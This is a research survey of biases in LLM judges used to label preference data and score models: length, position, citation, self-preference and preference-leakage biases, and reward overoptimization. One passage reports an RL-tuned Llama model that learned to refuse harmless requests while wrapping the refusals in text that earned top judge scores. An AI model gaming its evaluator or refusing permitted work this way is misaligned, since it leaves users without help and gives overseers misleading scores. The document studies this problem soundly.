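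Some newer judges penalize padding instead of rewarding it. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) inserted irrelevant cues into pairs of answers and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the same prompt again. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but the five judges from 2026 penalized it enough that the better answer lost some comparisons it had won without padding. Readers dislike padding too, but the study had no human raters, so it doesn't show how much of this penalty they would share.

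The evidence therefore doesn't support the old complaint that GPT-4o simply rewards wordiness, but it doesn't rule out a smaller bias toward the longer answer when two answers differ greatly in length. Long training can turn even a small bias into noticeably longer answers, as at least one experiment with GPT-4o's labels has found.

### Position, citations and tone

Findings on position bias vary more between studies. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the two answers changed 37 of 100 verdicts beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, and at most 6 for any judge from 2026. Soumik found almost no position bias in GPT-4o or the other four judges.

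The difference probably comes from the pairs. Soumik showed the judge the same answer twice and allowed a tie, which made the question easy. Lukassen and colleagues used pairs from public DPO datasets, on which GPT-4o picked the answer labeled better only 65% of the time. An earlier study with the same title as Soumik's, *Judging the Judges*, covered 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations and found that position bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers.

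Position bias is the least harmful bias in training labels, provided the pipeline shuffles the order of the responses. A preference for the first slot is then unrelated to the responses' content, so it acts like random noise and the formula for ε applies. The bias becomes systematic if one kind of response always comes first, for example when a script puts the tuned model's answer before the reference answer in every comparison.

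A model can easily learn to produce citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, labeled by researchers and then by four open judges (versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Skywork). The study estimated the effect of each feature while holding other features, including length, constant. In the researchers' labels, an increase of one standard deviation in the variety of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points.

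The four judges, which did not include GPT-4o, favored variety in sources about three to four times as much as people did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. Skywork penalized a typical increase in the number of citations by 12.8 points, while two of the other judges showed no significant effect. The human annotators could open the cited sources and the judges could not, so a model tuned on these judges' labels would learn to display a wide range of sources whether or not they supported the text.

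Lukassen and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo invent citations and rewrite answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The 2026 judges reacted to both cues at least as strongly as the 2024 judges did. Some of the citations were implausible, so a judge may have been right to mark an answer down for one. The emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear.

Across all the cues in the study, GPT-4o changed an average of 8.7 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, and the 2026 judges changed between 8.6 and 11.3. A newer judge is therefore not necessarily less biased. The newer judges have mostly lost the position bias but react to other cues.

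### When the labeler also keeps the score

In the invented example, the longer answers won 65% of the judge's comparisons and 29% of people's. A team that used the same judge to label its training data and score the result would see only the 65%, and would report that tuning had worked. This evaluation is circular because the win rate would rise as the model learned the judge's taste, whether or not people shared that taste.

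A score from the same judge that labeled the training data can still help catch mistakes. If the win rate does not rise, something is wrong with the training code or the settings. The score can also show which of two methods fits a given set of labels more closely, but not which one people would prefer. The method that fits the labels better also absorbs more of the judge's bias, so the error can differ between the two, and the comparison can be wrong even when both had the same labels and the same scorer.

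Scoring with a different model reveals the judge's tastes only if that model doesn't share them. Researchers have studied whether a judge favors its own text (self-preference) or the output of models that learned from it (preference leakage).

### Self-preference

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had a panel of models answer medical questions and then rank one another's answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the rest of the panel did. Every judge favored itself, including those whose answers were among the weakest, and neither the quality of the answers nor explicit knowledge of who wrote them explained this preference. Because the paper compared the judges with other models rather than with doctors, it shows that they cannot all be right but not how far each one is from human opinion.

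Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve pairs of a judge and a related model to see whether the judge favored that model's responses more than human annotators and unrelated judges did. In nine pairs it did, by 5.2 to 11.0 points. The effect was largest for overall quality and naturalness, at more than 5 points on average, and smallest for safety, at 1.7.

Family membership alone does not predict the bias. GPT-4o-mini favored its own responses by 10.0 points but disfavored those of GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) by 7.0 points. GPT-5 favored the same GPT-4 responses by 11.0 points, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavored its own.

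Self-preference matters for training as well as scoring. In the Tülu 3 pipeline, GPT-4o rates responses from a pool that includes its own. If it shares GPT-4o-mini's self-preference, its own responses will be labeled "chosen" more often than people would choose them, and DPO will then train the new model to write more like GPT-4o. The added term in the formula is then resemblance to GPT-4o instead of length.

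### Preference leakage

Li and colleagues tested whether a judge also favors models trained on its own answers. They gave 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback to GPT-4o (November 2024), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and trained students on each model's answers. The students were Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, taken before any instruction training to avoid the influence of other models. The same three models that wrote the answers then judged the students against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, two benchmarks of open-ended questions.

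The preference leakage score for two judges measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score is the mean of this excess for the two judges.

| Pair of judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
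|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score of 23.6% would result if each judge gave its own student 62% and the other judge gave that student 38%. A gap that large can determine which student appears better.

The near-zero scores for the GPT-4o and Llama pair are more likely to mean that the two judges have similar tastes than that neither favors its student, since both did when paired with Gemini. If so, a researcher who used Llama to check a model trained on GPT-4o's answers would not detect that GPT-4o favors it.

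These students learned from text that the judges wrote, but in preference tuning the judge may supply only the labels. Li and colleagues tested this too. They first trained Mistral on human-written answers, then sampled two responses to each prompt and had GPT-4o and Gemini label the pairs for DPO. The leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. If the two judges were equally biased, a model would win about 53% of comparisons scored by its own labeler and 47% of those scored by the other judge. That inflation is modest, but it is enough to decide a close contest between two tuning methods. Tülu 3 falls between the two set-ups, since GPT-4o supplied all of the labels and some of the responses.

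Scoring with a model related to the labeler, instead of the labeler itself, reduces leakage but doesn't remove it. The leakage score was 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 2.8% when the judges were the more distantly related GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. AlpacaEval 2's standard judge is a preview version of GPT-4, which is related to GPT-4o, so such leakage may account for part of Tülu 3's large gain on that benchmark.

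Hiding which student wrote each answer does not help, because the judges don't seem to recognize their own students' answers anyway. When GPT-4o was asked which of two answers came from its own student, it was right 52% of the time, which is about chance. A small text classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time. The text therefore contains features that distinguish the students, and the judges respond to those features without being able to identify them.

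To find the source of the leakage, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers without changing their meaning. Removing the style cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%. About half of the leakage seems to come from how the answers are written. The rest could come from content, or from style that the rewriting missed.

### An experiment with a stand-in for people

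To observe tuning fit a model to a judge's errors, researchers need to know the true preference at every step of training, which would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using gpt-oss-120b, a strong open model from OpenAI, in place of the human population. They defined its scores as the true preferences and called it the gold-standard judge.

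The researchers had gpt-oss-120b score responses from the Tülu 3 preference data from 0 to 9, and used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges based on Alibaba's Qwen3. Ordinary judges learned to output a score directly, while reasoning judges also learned to imitate the reasoning gpt-oss-120b wrote before each score. The researchers then trained three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning for up to 1,200 steps, using the small judges' scores as the reward. During training, gpt-oss-120b scored the models' answers to 1,000 separate prompts.

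Models trained with ordinary judges soon scored close to the maximum of 9 from those judges. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell, because the models had learned to produce what the training judge rewarded and gpt-oss-120b did not. The fall occurred with training judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though it came later with larger ones.

The reasoning judges only appeared to solve the problem. Scores from gpt-oss-120b rose along with those from the training judge, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. But when Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from the most successful model, a tuned Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it consistently refused harmless requests and surrounded the refusal with text that led the judge to rate it highly. They rewrote the instructions to gpt-oss-120b several times to warn against this pattern, but it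 still gave high scores.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing questions of Arena-Hard's second version, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the tuned Llama beat the reference model in 89.6% of comparisons, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder technical questions. GPT-4.1's own answers scored lower, at 78.6% and 60.6%, so in this case self-preference did not stop the trick from working.

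A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set did not predict the results of training with that judge. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the largest ordinary judge scored 0.88 and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 0.89, yet they produced opposite curves in training. Even the better curve came from a model that no user would want. Adding scoring guidelines written by gpt-oss-120b raised the ordinary judge's agreement to 0.90, but the models trained under it still went wrong.

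The experiment is a worst case in some respects. Reinforcement learning let the model try millions of outputs on a live judge and keep what worked, whereas DPO on a fixed dataset such as Tülu 3's doesn't let the model test outputs on the judge. Only the Llama models, not the Qwen-based ones, did so well on Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b also come from the same company, so the result does not show that the trick would work on a judge from another family. Still, the experiment shows that useless answers can get a high score from a second judge, and that reading a few dozen outputs can reveal problems that neither judge's scores reflect.

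### What the usual remedies leave uncorrected

Running every pair in both orders corrects only for position. Biases related to length, formatting and resemblance to the judge's own writing remain, because those features stay with the response in either position. Swapping also loses data if the pipeline discards verdicts that change. Mikhailov and colleagues found that only 67% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts stayed the same after the swap, and the discarded pairs are probably the closest ones, for which careful labels would have been most informative. Soumik found that swapping produced only a small and statistically insignificant gain in GPT-4o's agreement with people.

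Telling the judge to ignore length, the easiest remedy for length bias, has very little effect. When Hou and colleagues added such an instruction, at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same.

A statistical correction like AlpacaEval's adjusts the final score, but by then the biased labels have already shaped the model, and users will still get its long answers. The correction may also remove too much. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits a win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and does not depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in the response, which does depend on length. People value information, so a correction should leave length with the same effect it has on human preferences rather than no effect, and measuring that effect requires human labels.

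A second judge from another model family is the most promising of the three remedies, because it can expose biases specific to the first. If two judges have biases b₁ and b₂ toward the same feature, averaging their rewards leaves a bias of (b₁ + b₂)/2, which is zero only if the biases are equal and opposite. In Soumik's data, the length biases of Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama would partly cancel. All five judges favored markdown, so any panel drawn from them would favor it too.

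Shared errors seem to be common. In the PRIMEAPE data, the five best judges agreed with one another (kappa 0.46) more than with people (0.28). When one of them was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38%. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator gave a different one. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best judge alone. Judges from different companies agreed about as much as judges from the same one, with an average kappa of 0.29 between model families and 0.30 within them. Only one annotator labeled each comparison, so some of these "errors" are probably the annotator's, but that can't explain why the judges agree so well with one another.

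Lukassen and colleagues found the same with emotional tone. Some rewrites reversed nearly every LLM judge's verdict while others affected almost none, and the choice of prompt accounted for 90% of the variation. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions that used two judges, therefore treats their agreement as evidence of consistency, not as proof that users would agree.

Li and colleagues also tried to correct the judge directly. They took human-labeled comparisons that included an answer from a student of GPT-4, and measured how much more often GPT-4 erred in the student's favor than against it. The difference was 17.8 points at first and 18.3 with a prompt meant to reduce the bias. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 15.6. The best method, which adjusted GPT-4's scores using a separate set of examples, reduced the difference to 7.3.

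## Why a judge that is too consistent hides overoptimization

The second premise can also fail because the judge makes too few random errors. Human labels are inconsistent, and some effects of preference tuning depend on that inconsistency, so an experiment with a more consistent labeler may never show them.

### A rising score and falling quality

Overoptimization is the stage of training when the reward model's score still rises while people's preference for the outputs falls. A reward model learns from a limited set of labels, so it only approximates what the raters want. Early in tuning, people like most of the responses it scores highly. Later, the language model finds responses that score well for other reasons.

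*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect without human raters, because plotting the whole curve would have taken too many paid labels. Instead, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labeled 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized against the smaller models using either PPO, which changes the language model itself, or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, so a larger n means more optimization.

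With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen responses have moved from what the original model typically writes. The peak comes at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, that is d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates per prompt, and drawing more candidates than that makes the chosen response worse. Larger reward models and more labels both reduced the problem.

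The gold model's labels always favored the response it scored higher, so they contained no random noise, but overoptimization still appeared. The same thing happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where gpt-oss-120b replaced human raters. A consistent labeler therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization, but it can delay it past the point where an experiment stops.

The effect also appears when people do the scoring. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), human evaluators found that a model tuned with plain PPO had improved by step 79 and become much worse by step 158, while the reward model's score kept rising.

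### AlpacaFarm's three labelers

The main evidence that a judge can hide overoptimization comes from *AlpacaFarm*. Dubois and colleagues first trained LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, on 10,000 example answers. The model then wrote two responses to each of another 10,000 instructions, and three kinds of labeler chose between them.

The human labels came from crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers gave 34 crowdworkers a qualification test of 25 pairs and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' choices more than 70% of the time. They later dropped one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. (The paper's limitations section gives the number of crowdworkers as 13.) Both filters removed people with unusual judgments, so the remaining raters probably varied less and agreed with GPT-4 more than ordinary crowdworkers would.

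The second labeler was GPT-4 with a single prompt and a temperature of 0. The third was a pool of 13 simulated annotators, made by giving different prompts to GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, Davinci003, at a temperature of 1. Two of the 13 had instructions to prefer long or short answers. The researchers flipped 25% of the pool's training labels at random, but scored the finished models with the pool's unflipped labels.

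Dubois and colleagues compared the labelers' consistency by measuring how often one label differed from the majority of three others for the same pair. This rate, which they call the variance, was 0.35 for the human raters, 0.1 for the single GPT-4 prompt, and 0.43 for the noisy pool (0.26 without the flips).

In the study, GPT-4 agreed with the majority vote of human raters 65% of the time, and a person did so 66% of the time. These rates don't measure consistency, which differed: GPT-4 made nearly the same choices every time, while people's choices varied.

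### Where the curves diverge

Dubois and colleagues trained a reward model on each set of labels and optimized against it with PPO, best-of-n, and expert iteration, which trains the model on its own best-of-n responses. With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as optimization continued. Labels from the noisy pool produced the same pattern, and in both cases PPO's win rate peaked after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates didn't fall. The researchers write that this leads to the "false conclusion" that the methods can be optimized for much longer than they really can.

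The labeler also changed which method looked best. With the single GPT-4 prompt, best-of-1024 was much better than PPO. With human labels, PPO won 55.1% of comparisons against the Davinci003 reference model, and best-of-1024 won 50.7%. Best-of-16 had already reached 51%, so drawing 64 times as many candidates did not raise the win rate.

Each labeler in this comparison also scored the models tuned on its own labels, which makes the GPT-4 curve circular. Human raters scored only one model from the GPT-4 run, trained with PPO for 30 steps, so nobody knows where their preference for those models would have peaked.

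GPT-4 can detect overoptimization when the training labels come from another source. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to tune models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The win rates, as scored by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point, and most of the runs with loose limits on that movement did best after a quarter of the data. The fall seen in AlpacaFarm can therefore also occur in methods without a separate reward model. GPT-4's scores seem to miss the decline when GPT-4 also supplies the training labels.

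### How random errors become exploitable

Random errors average out in a large enough dataset, but they matter here because AlpacaFarm had only 10,000 labels. Flipping a quarter of them leaves roughly as much information as 2,500 clean labels, according to the formula for random flips. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, although those were different models, so the threshold may differ.

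A reward model trained on noisy labels makes more mistakes, and unlike the random errors in the labels, its mistakes are consistent. It gives the same response the same wrong score every time, so optimization can find such responses and produce more of them.

One of these mistakes is relying on length. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a human preference dataset, after randomly swapping some of the labels. The correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.39 with half the labels swapped, which left no information about preference in the labels.

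Accuracy on new response pairs, the usual check on a reward model, does little to reveal this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that flipping labels has little effect on this accuracy but lowers the model's confidence, moving its predicted probabilities toward 50%.

AlpacaFarm's own tests suggest that label noise is the main cause of overoptimization. When Dubois and colleagues flipped labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, best-of-n began to overoptimize. When they used the pool of 13 annotators without flips, it did not, so variety among simulated annotators wasn't enough to cause overoptimization.

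Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a public gold model, a reward model that the AlpacaFarm team had trained on human preferences. Even with up to 12,500 candidates per prompt, they found overoptimization difficult to observe in best-of-n unless they flipped 25% of the labels. Gao and colleagues had observed it with clean labels, but with up to 60,000 candidates. AlpacaFarm stopped at 1,024 and used a larger reward model than any of theirs, which may be why the GPT-4 curve never turned downward.

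Coste and colleagues also found that averaging the scores of five reward models prevented overoptimization in best-of-n when the labels were clean, but not when 25% of them were flipped. With the flipped labels, only more cautious rules worked, such as using the lowest of the five scores. A team that tests remedies on a very consistent judge's labels could therefore choose one that fails on noisier human labels.

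### What carried over to human raters

AlpacaFarm is also the best-known evidence in favor of substitution, because most of its ranking of methods did carry over. Dubois and colleagues tuned models on the noisy pool's labels and scored them with the pool, then did the same with human labels and human scoring. For the four models they had not trained, only the scoring differed. All win rates are against Davinci003:

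| Model | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (not trained by the team) | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT (not trained by the team) | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| LLaMA 7B trained on 52,000 example answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| LLaMA 7B trained on 10,000 example answers (the starting point) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
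| Further training on the preferred responses only | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 (not trained by the team) | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B before any tuning (not trained by the team) | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.98, where 1 means the same order. The simulation reversed two human rankings, which placed PPO above ChatGPT and the model trained on 10,000 examples above the one trained on 52,000. Dubois and colleagues don't consider either reversal a major mistake, because they would not expect a tuned 7-billion-parameter model to be much better than ChatGPT, or more examples to make a model much worse.

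The 0.98 correlation is partly due to easy cases, since almost any labeler would rank GPT-4 first and untuned LLaMA last. Without the four models that the team did not train, the correlation is 0.94, which is the value that swapping one pair of neighbors in a ranking of six models produces. That is a good result, but six models are too few to show how often a close comparison would come out the other way.

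The ranking of the methods carried over from simulation to human feedback better than their win rates did. PPO's win rate against the reference model, Davinci003, was 46.8% in simulation but 55.1% when humans provided both the labels and the scores. The simulation therefore wrongly showed PPO losing to Davinci003.

The best training settings also differed. PPO penalizes moving away from the starting model, and the team chose a penalty ten times as strong for human labels (0.02) as for simulated ones (0.002). After 80 steps, responses averaged 624 characters with human labels and 863 with simulated ones, up from 278 before tuning. The weaker penalty may explain part of the extra length with simulated labels.

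These correlations come from the noisy pool, not the single GPT-4 prompt. A pipeline like Tülu 3's, which uses one GPT-4o snapshot and adds no noise, is more like the single prompt. Dubois and colleagues published only a partial ranking for the single-prompt labeler, and it reversed the order of PPO and best-of-1024.

### The more faithful simulator trains the worse model

The noisy pool predicted the behavior of human-labeled training better than the single GPT-4 prompt did, but its labels were worse for training a model that people like. Dubois and colleagues had their crowdworkers score models tuned on each kind of label:

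| Model | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16 on human labels | 51% |
| PPO on single-prompt GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| Starting model, before preference tuning | 44% |
| PPO on the noisy pool's labels | 43% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the noisy pool's 43% is indistinguishable from the result without preference tuning. Tuning on GPT-4's labels gained about 6 points, and tuning on human labels gained about 11.

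Whether a judge should be consistent therefore depends on what its labels are for. A team that wants a good model and can't afford human raters should prefer the single prompt, because flipping labels discards information the model could have learned from. A team studying how long to train on human labels, or which method suits them, needs data with the flaws of human labels. The success of a model tuned on a consistent judge's labels doesn't prove that the judge simulates people well, because in AlpacaFarm a judge could produce a good model without doing so.

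Noise can't be the whole explanation, though. Human labels were far less consistent than GPT-4's and still produced the best model. The human-labeled model had an advantage in this test, since the same group of crowdworkers supplied its labels and scored the results. People's inconsistency also probably did less damage than random flips would, because people mostly disagree about close pairs, where picking the "wrong" response does little harm.

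### Adding noise on purpose

A researcher can easily keep the judge and flip some of its labels, and in AlpacaFarm, flipping 25% of them restored the missing decline. That was the lowest of the three rates tested (17.5%, 25% and 35%) that produced overoptimization, not a measured human error rate. Dubois and colleagues could choose it because they already had the human curve to compare with. A researcher who has only a judge doesn't know which rate is right.

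Later work adopted the figure anyway. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses 25% noise "to more closely model real-world data distributions". Coste and colleagues justify it by noting that human annotators often disagree about 25% of the time or more. But the rate at which two raters disagree is higher than the rate at which each flips labels. If both independently flip 25% of their labels, they disagree on 37.5% of pairs, and a 25% disagreement rate corresponds to a flip rate of only about 15%. The figure is reasonable for AlpacaFarm's own raters, since a variance of 0.35 corresponds to a flip rate of about 27%.

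Flipping labels at random, even at the right rate, would put the errors in the wrong places. A labeler that is perfectly consistent except for flipping a quarter of its labels at random has a variance of 0.33. So does a group of people who all agree on a third of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. But the random flips corrupt a quarter of the labels on the clearest pairs, including ones where a response is plainly dangerous or false, while the people label every clear pair correctly. A reward model would therefore learn different things from the two datasets.

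Real human noise is closer to the second case. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes it as dependent on the item, with more disagreement over complex or ambiguous prompts. Its estimated noise rates for human datasets range from 3.6% in HelpSteer to 39% in HH-RLHF. Noise also varies by person, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out that one annotator can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. A single flip rate can't represent this variation, some of which may reflect real differences in preference rather than errors.

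A judge can match the human variance and still be much worse than a person at predicting what people would choose. The documentation for AlpacaEval reports the same variance measure, as a percentage, for several judges. ChatGPT scored 34.1, almost the same as the human raters' 34.3, but it agreed with the majority of human raters only 57.3% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a person.

Label errors can be simulated more realistically. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), which compares sequences of actions rather than written answers, draws each label at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, so errors are common on close pairs and rare on clear ones. It also discards pairs where neither option is good enough, records near-ties as ties, gives unequal weight to different parts of a sequence, and then flips some of the remaining labels. This method fixes the worst fault of uniform flips, but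 choosing its settings well still takes human data.

Another option is to have the judge imitate particular people. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave judges examples of one evaluator's past choices and tested how often they correctly predicted that person's other choices. Average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 48.0% for harmlessness and from 49.6% to 51.0% for helpfulness, where random guessing would score 33.3%. These small gains suggest that a pool of imitated individuals would still not vary the way real people do.

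### No repeat with GPT-4o

Nobody appears to have published a replication of AlpacaFarm's three-way comparison with GPT-4o or a newer judge. The result therefore rests on one 2023 study that used one base model, short single-turn instructions and a small group of crowdworkers. Later work often reuses AlpacaFarm's materials without repeating the comparison. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for instance, takes its labels from the AlpacaFarm reward model rather than from people or GPT-4o.

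Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o would behave like the single GPT-4 prompt. AlpacaEval's table doesn't include GPT-4o, but its GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo judges have variances between 14.6 and 23.7, and Llama 3 70B has 8.2, all well below the human 34.3. Many of the newer judges that Norman and colleagues tested were also highly repeatable. Low variance makes late overoptimization more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the timing also depends on the number of labels, the size of the reward model and how hard the researchers optimize.

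*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (November 2026) reports an experiment with no human check. GPT-4o wrote the model answers, rated every candidate response, served as one of the two opponents in the final evaluation and judged that evaluation. Over successive rounds of tuning, average response length grew to 3,786 characters for a Llama model and 7,506 for a Mistral model. The paper lists the lack of a human-preference study as a limitation and warns that part of the measured gain may be resemblance to GPT-4o. Without human scores for each round, the experiment cannot show whether people would have preferred an earlier version of either model.

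## Disagreement among people and the single verdict of a judge

Replacing many raters with one judge casts doubt on the third premise, that the labeled data cover the same range of people and responses as human data. Whether this matters depends on what a label is supposed to record.

### One person, the majority or the population

A preference label could record what one person prefers, what most people prefer, or how preferences divide across a population. These differ only when people disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer an explanation in plain prose and 40% prefer bullet points. The majority's label is "prose", one person's label could be either, and only the 60/40 split describes the population.

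A single label can't show the split, but many labels together can. If a different random person labels each of several thousand such pairs, prose wins about 60% of them. The best-fitting gap in the Bradley-Terry model is then

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41.

A judge that picks the majority answer 95% of the time produces a gap of

ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94.

The judge's labels therefore make a mild majority preference look nearly unanimous. An agreement rate would not reveal this, because the judge would match a random rater on 59% of these pairs, while two random raters would match each other on only 52%.

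The exaggeration matters most when two preferences conflict. Suppose 90% of people prefer an answer without a factual mistake. With human labels, the gap for accuracy is ln 9, or 2.20, which is more than five times the gap for prose, so a reward model would score a correct answer in bullet points above an incorrect one in prose. If the judge picks the majority answer 95% of the time on both kinds of pair, both gaps are 2.94 and the reward model would score the two answers equally.

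Human data can also misstate how people are split. If three people label each pair and the researchers keep only the majority vote, prose wins 64.8% of the pairs and the gap grows to 0.61. Tuning can exaggerate the majority's preference much further. Under DPO, a model that starts out equally likely to write in either style ends up favoring prose by odds of e^(gap/β). With the original human gap of 0.41, it writes prose 60% of the time if β is 1, but 98% of the time if β is 0.1. People who like bullet points would then rarely get them, even though the labels recorded their share correctly. So a researcher who only wants the majority's favorite answer loses little by using a judge that reliably finds it.

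### How much people differ

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded who gave each rating in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023 and scored the responses on a slider. Up to four models responded to each opening message.

The ranking of the models depended on who was rating and what they talked about. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance, since rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a lot. In a US sample matched to the census, even the most popular model would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three random others, compared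 with 25% if participants chose at random.

PRISM probably overstates everyday disagreement, because Kirk and colleagues asked participants to spend two-thirds of their conversations on personal values or controversial subjects. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual votes on more ordinary requests from two human-labelled datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). They called a pair divergent if annotators disagreed about the better response and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divergent. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

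To find out why, three of the researchers read 50 divergent pairs from each dataset and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common cause, cited in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In one pair, the answers to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting and vague prompts were also common causes. Mistakes in a response, which some annotators might have missed, contributed to the disagreement in only 14% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These causes are the researchers' interpretations, since nobody asked the annotators for their reasons, but they suggest that most of the disagreement was about taste.

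Disagreement also depends on the subject. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs overall. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

Some apparent disagreement comes from forcing raters to pick a side. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) allowed ties, and 63% of the disagreements between its annotators were between a tie and a clear choice. When two annotators both picked a side, their average kappa was 0.68. These figures exclude a sixth annotator, who was dropped for agreeing with the other five less than they agreed with each other. Like AlpacaFarm's screening of crowdworkers, this exclusion makes the panel look more uniform than people in general.

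### What judges do with contested pairs

A judge that recognized contested pairs could call them ties, which would at least keep the reward gap small. Zhang and colleagues tested how often a judge named a winner:

| How annotators saw the pair | Judge named a winner, MultiPref | Judge named a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| They agreed on the better response | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
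| They disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| They disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge was about as decisive on the pairs people disagreed on most as on the pairs they agreed on. Zhang and colleagues say that the judge's prompt comes from the Arena-Hard benchmark but do not name the model, so the table does not show how GPT-4o in particular behaves.

On contested pairs, the judge also tended to favor responses that answered the request over those that refused or asked for clarification. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply with a potentially harmful request, the judge chose the response that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. On vague prompts, it gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked the user to clarify. A developer may have good reasons to prefer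 refusals or clarifying questions, but a model with that policy would lose under this judge regardless of how many users approved of it.

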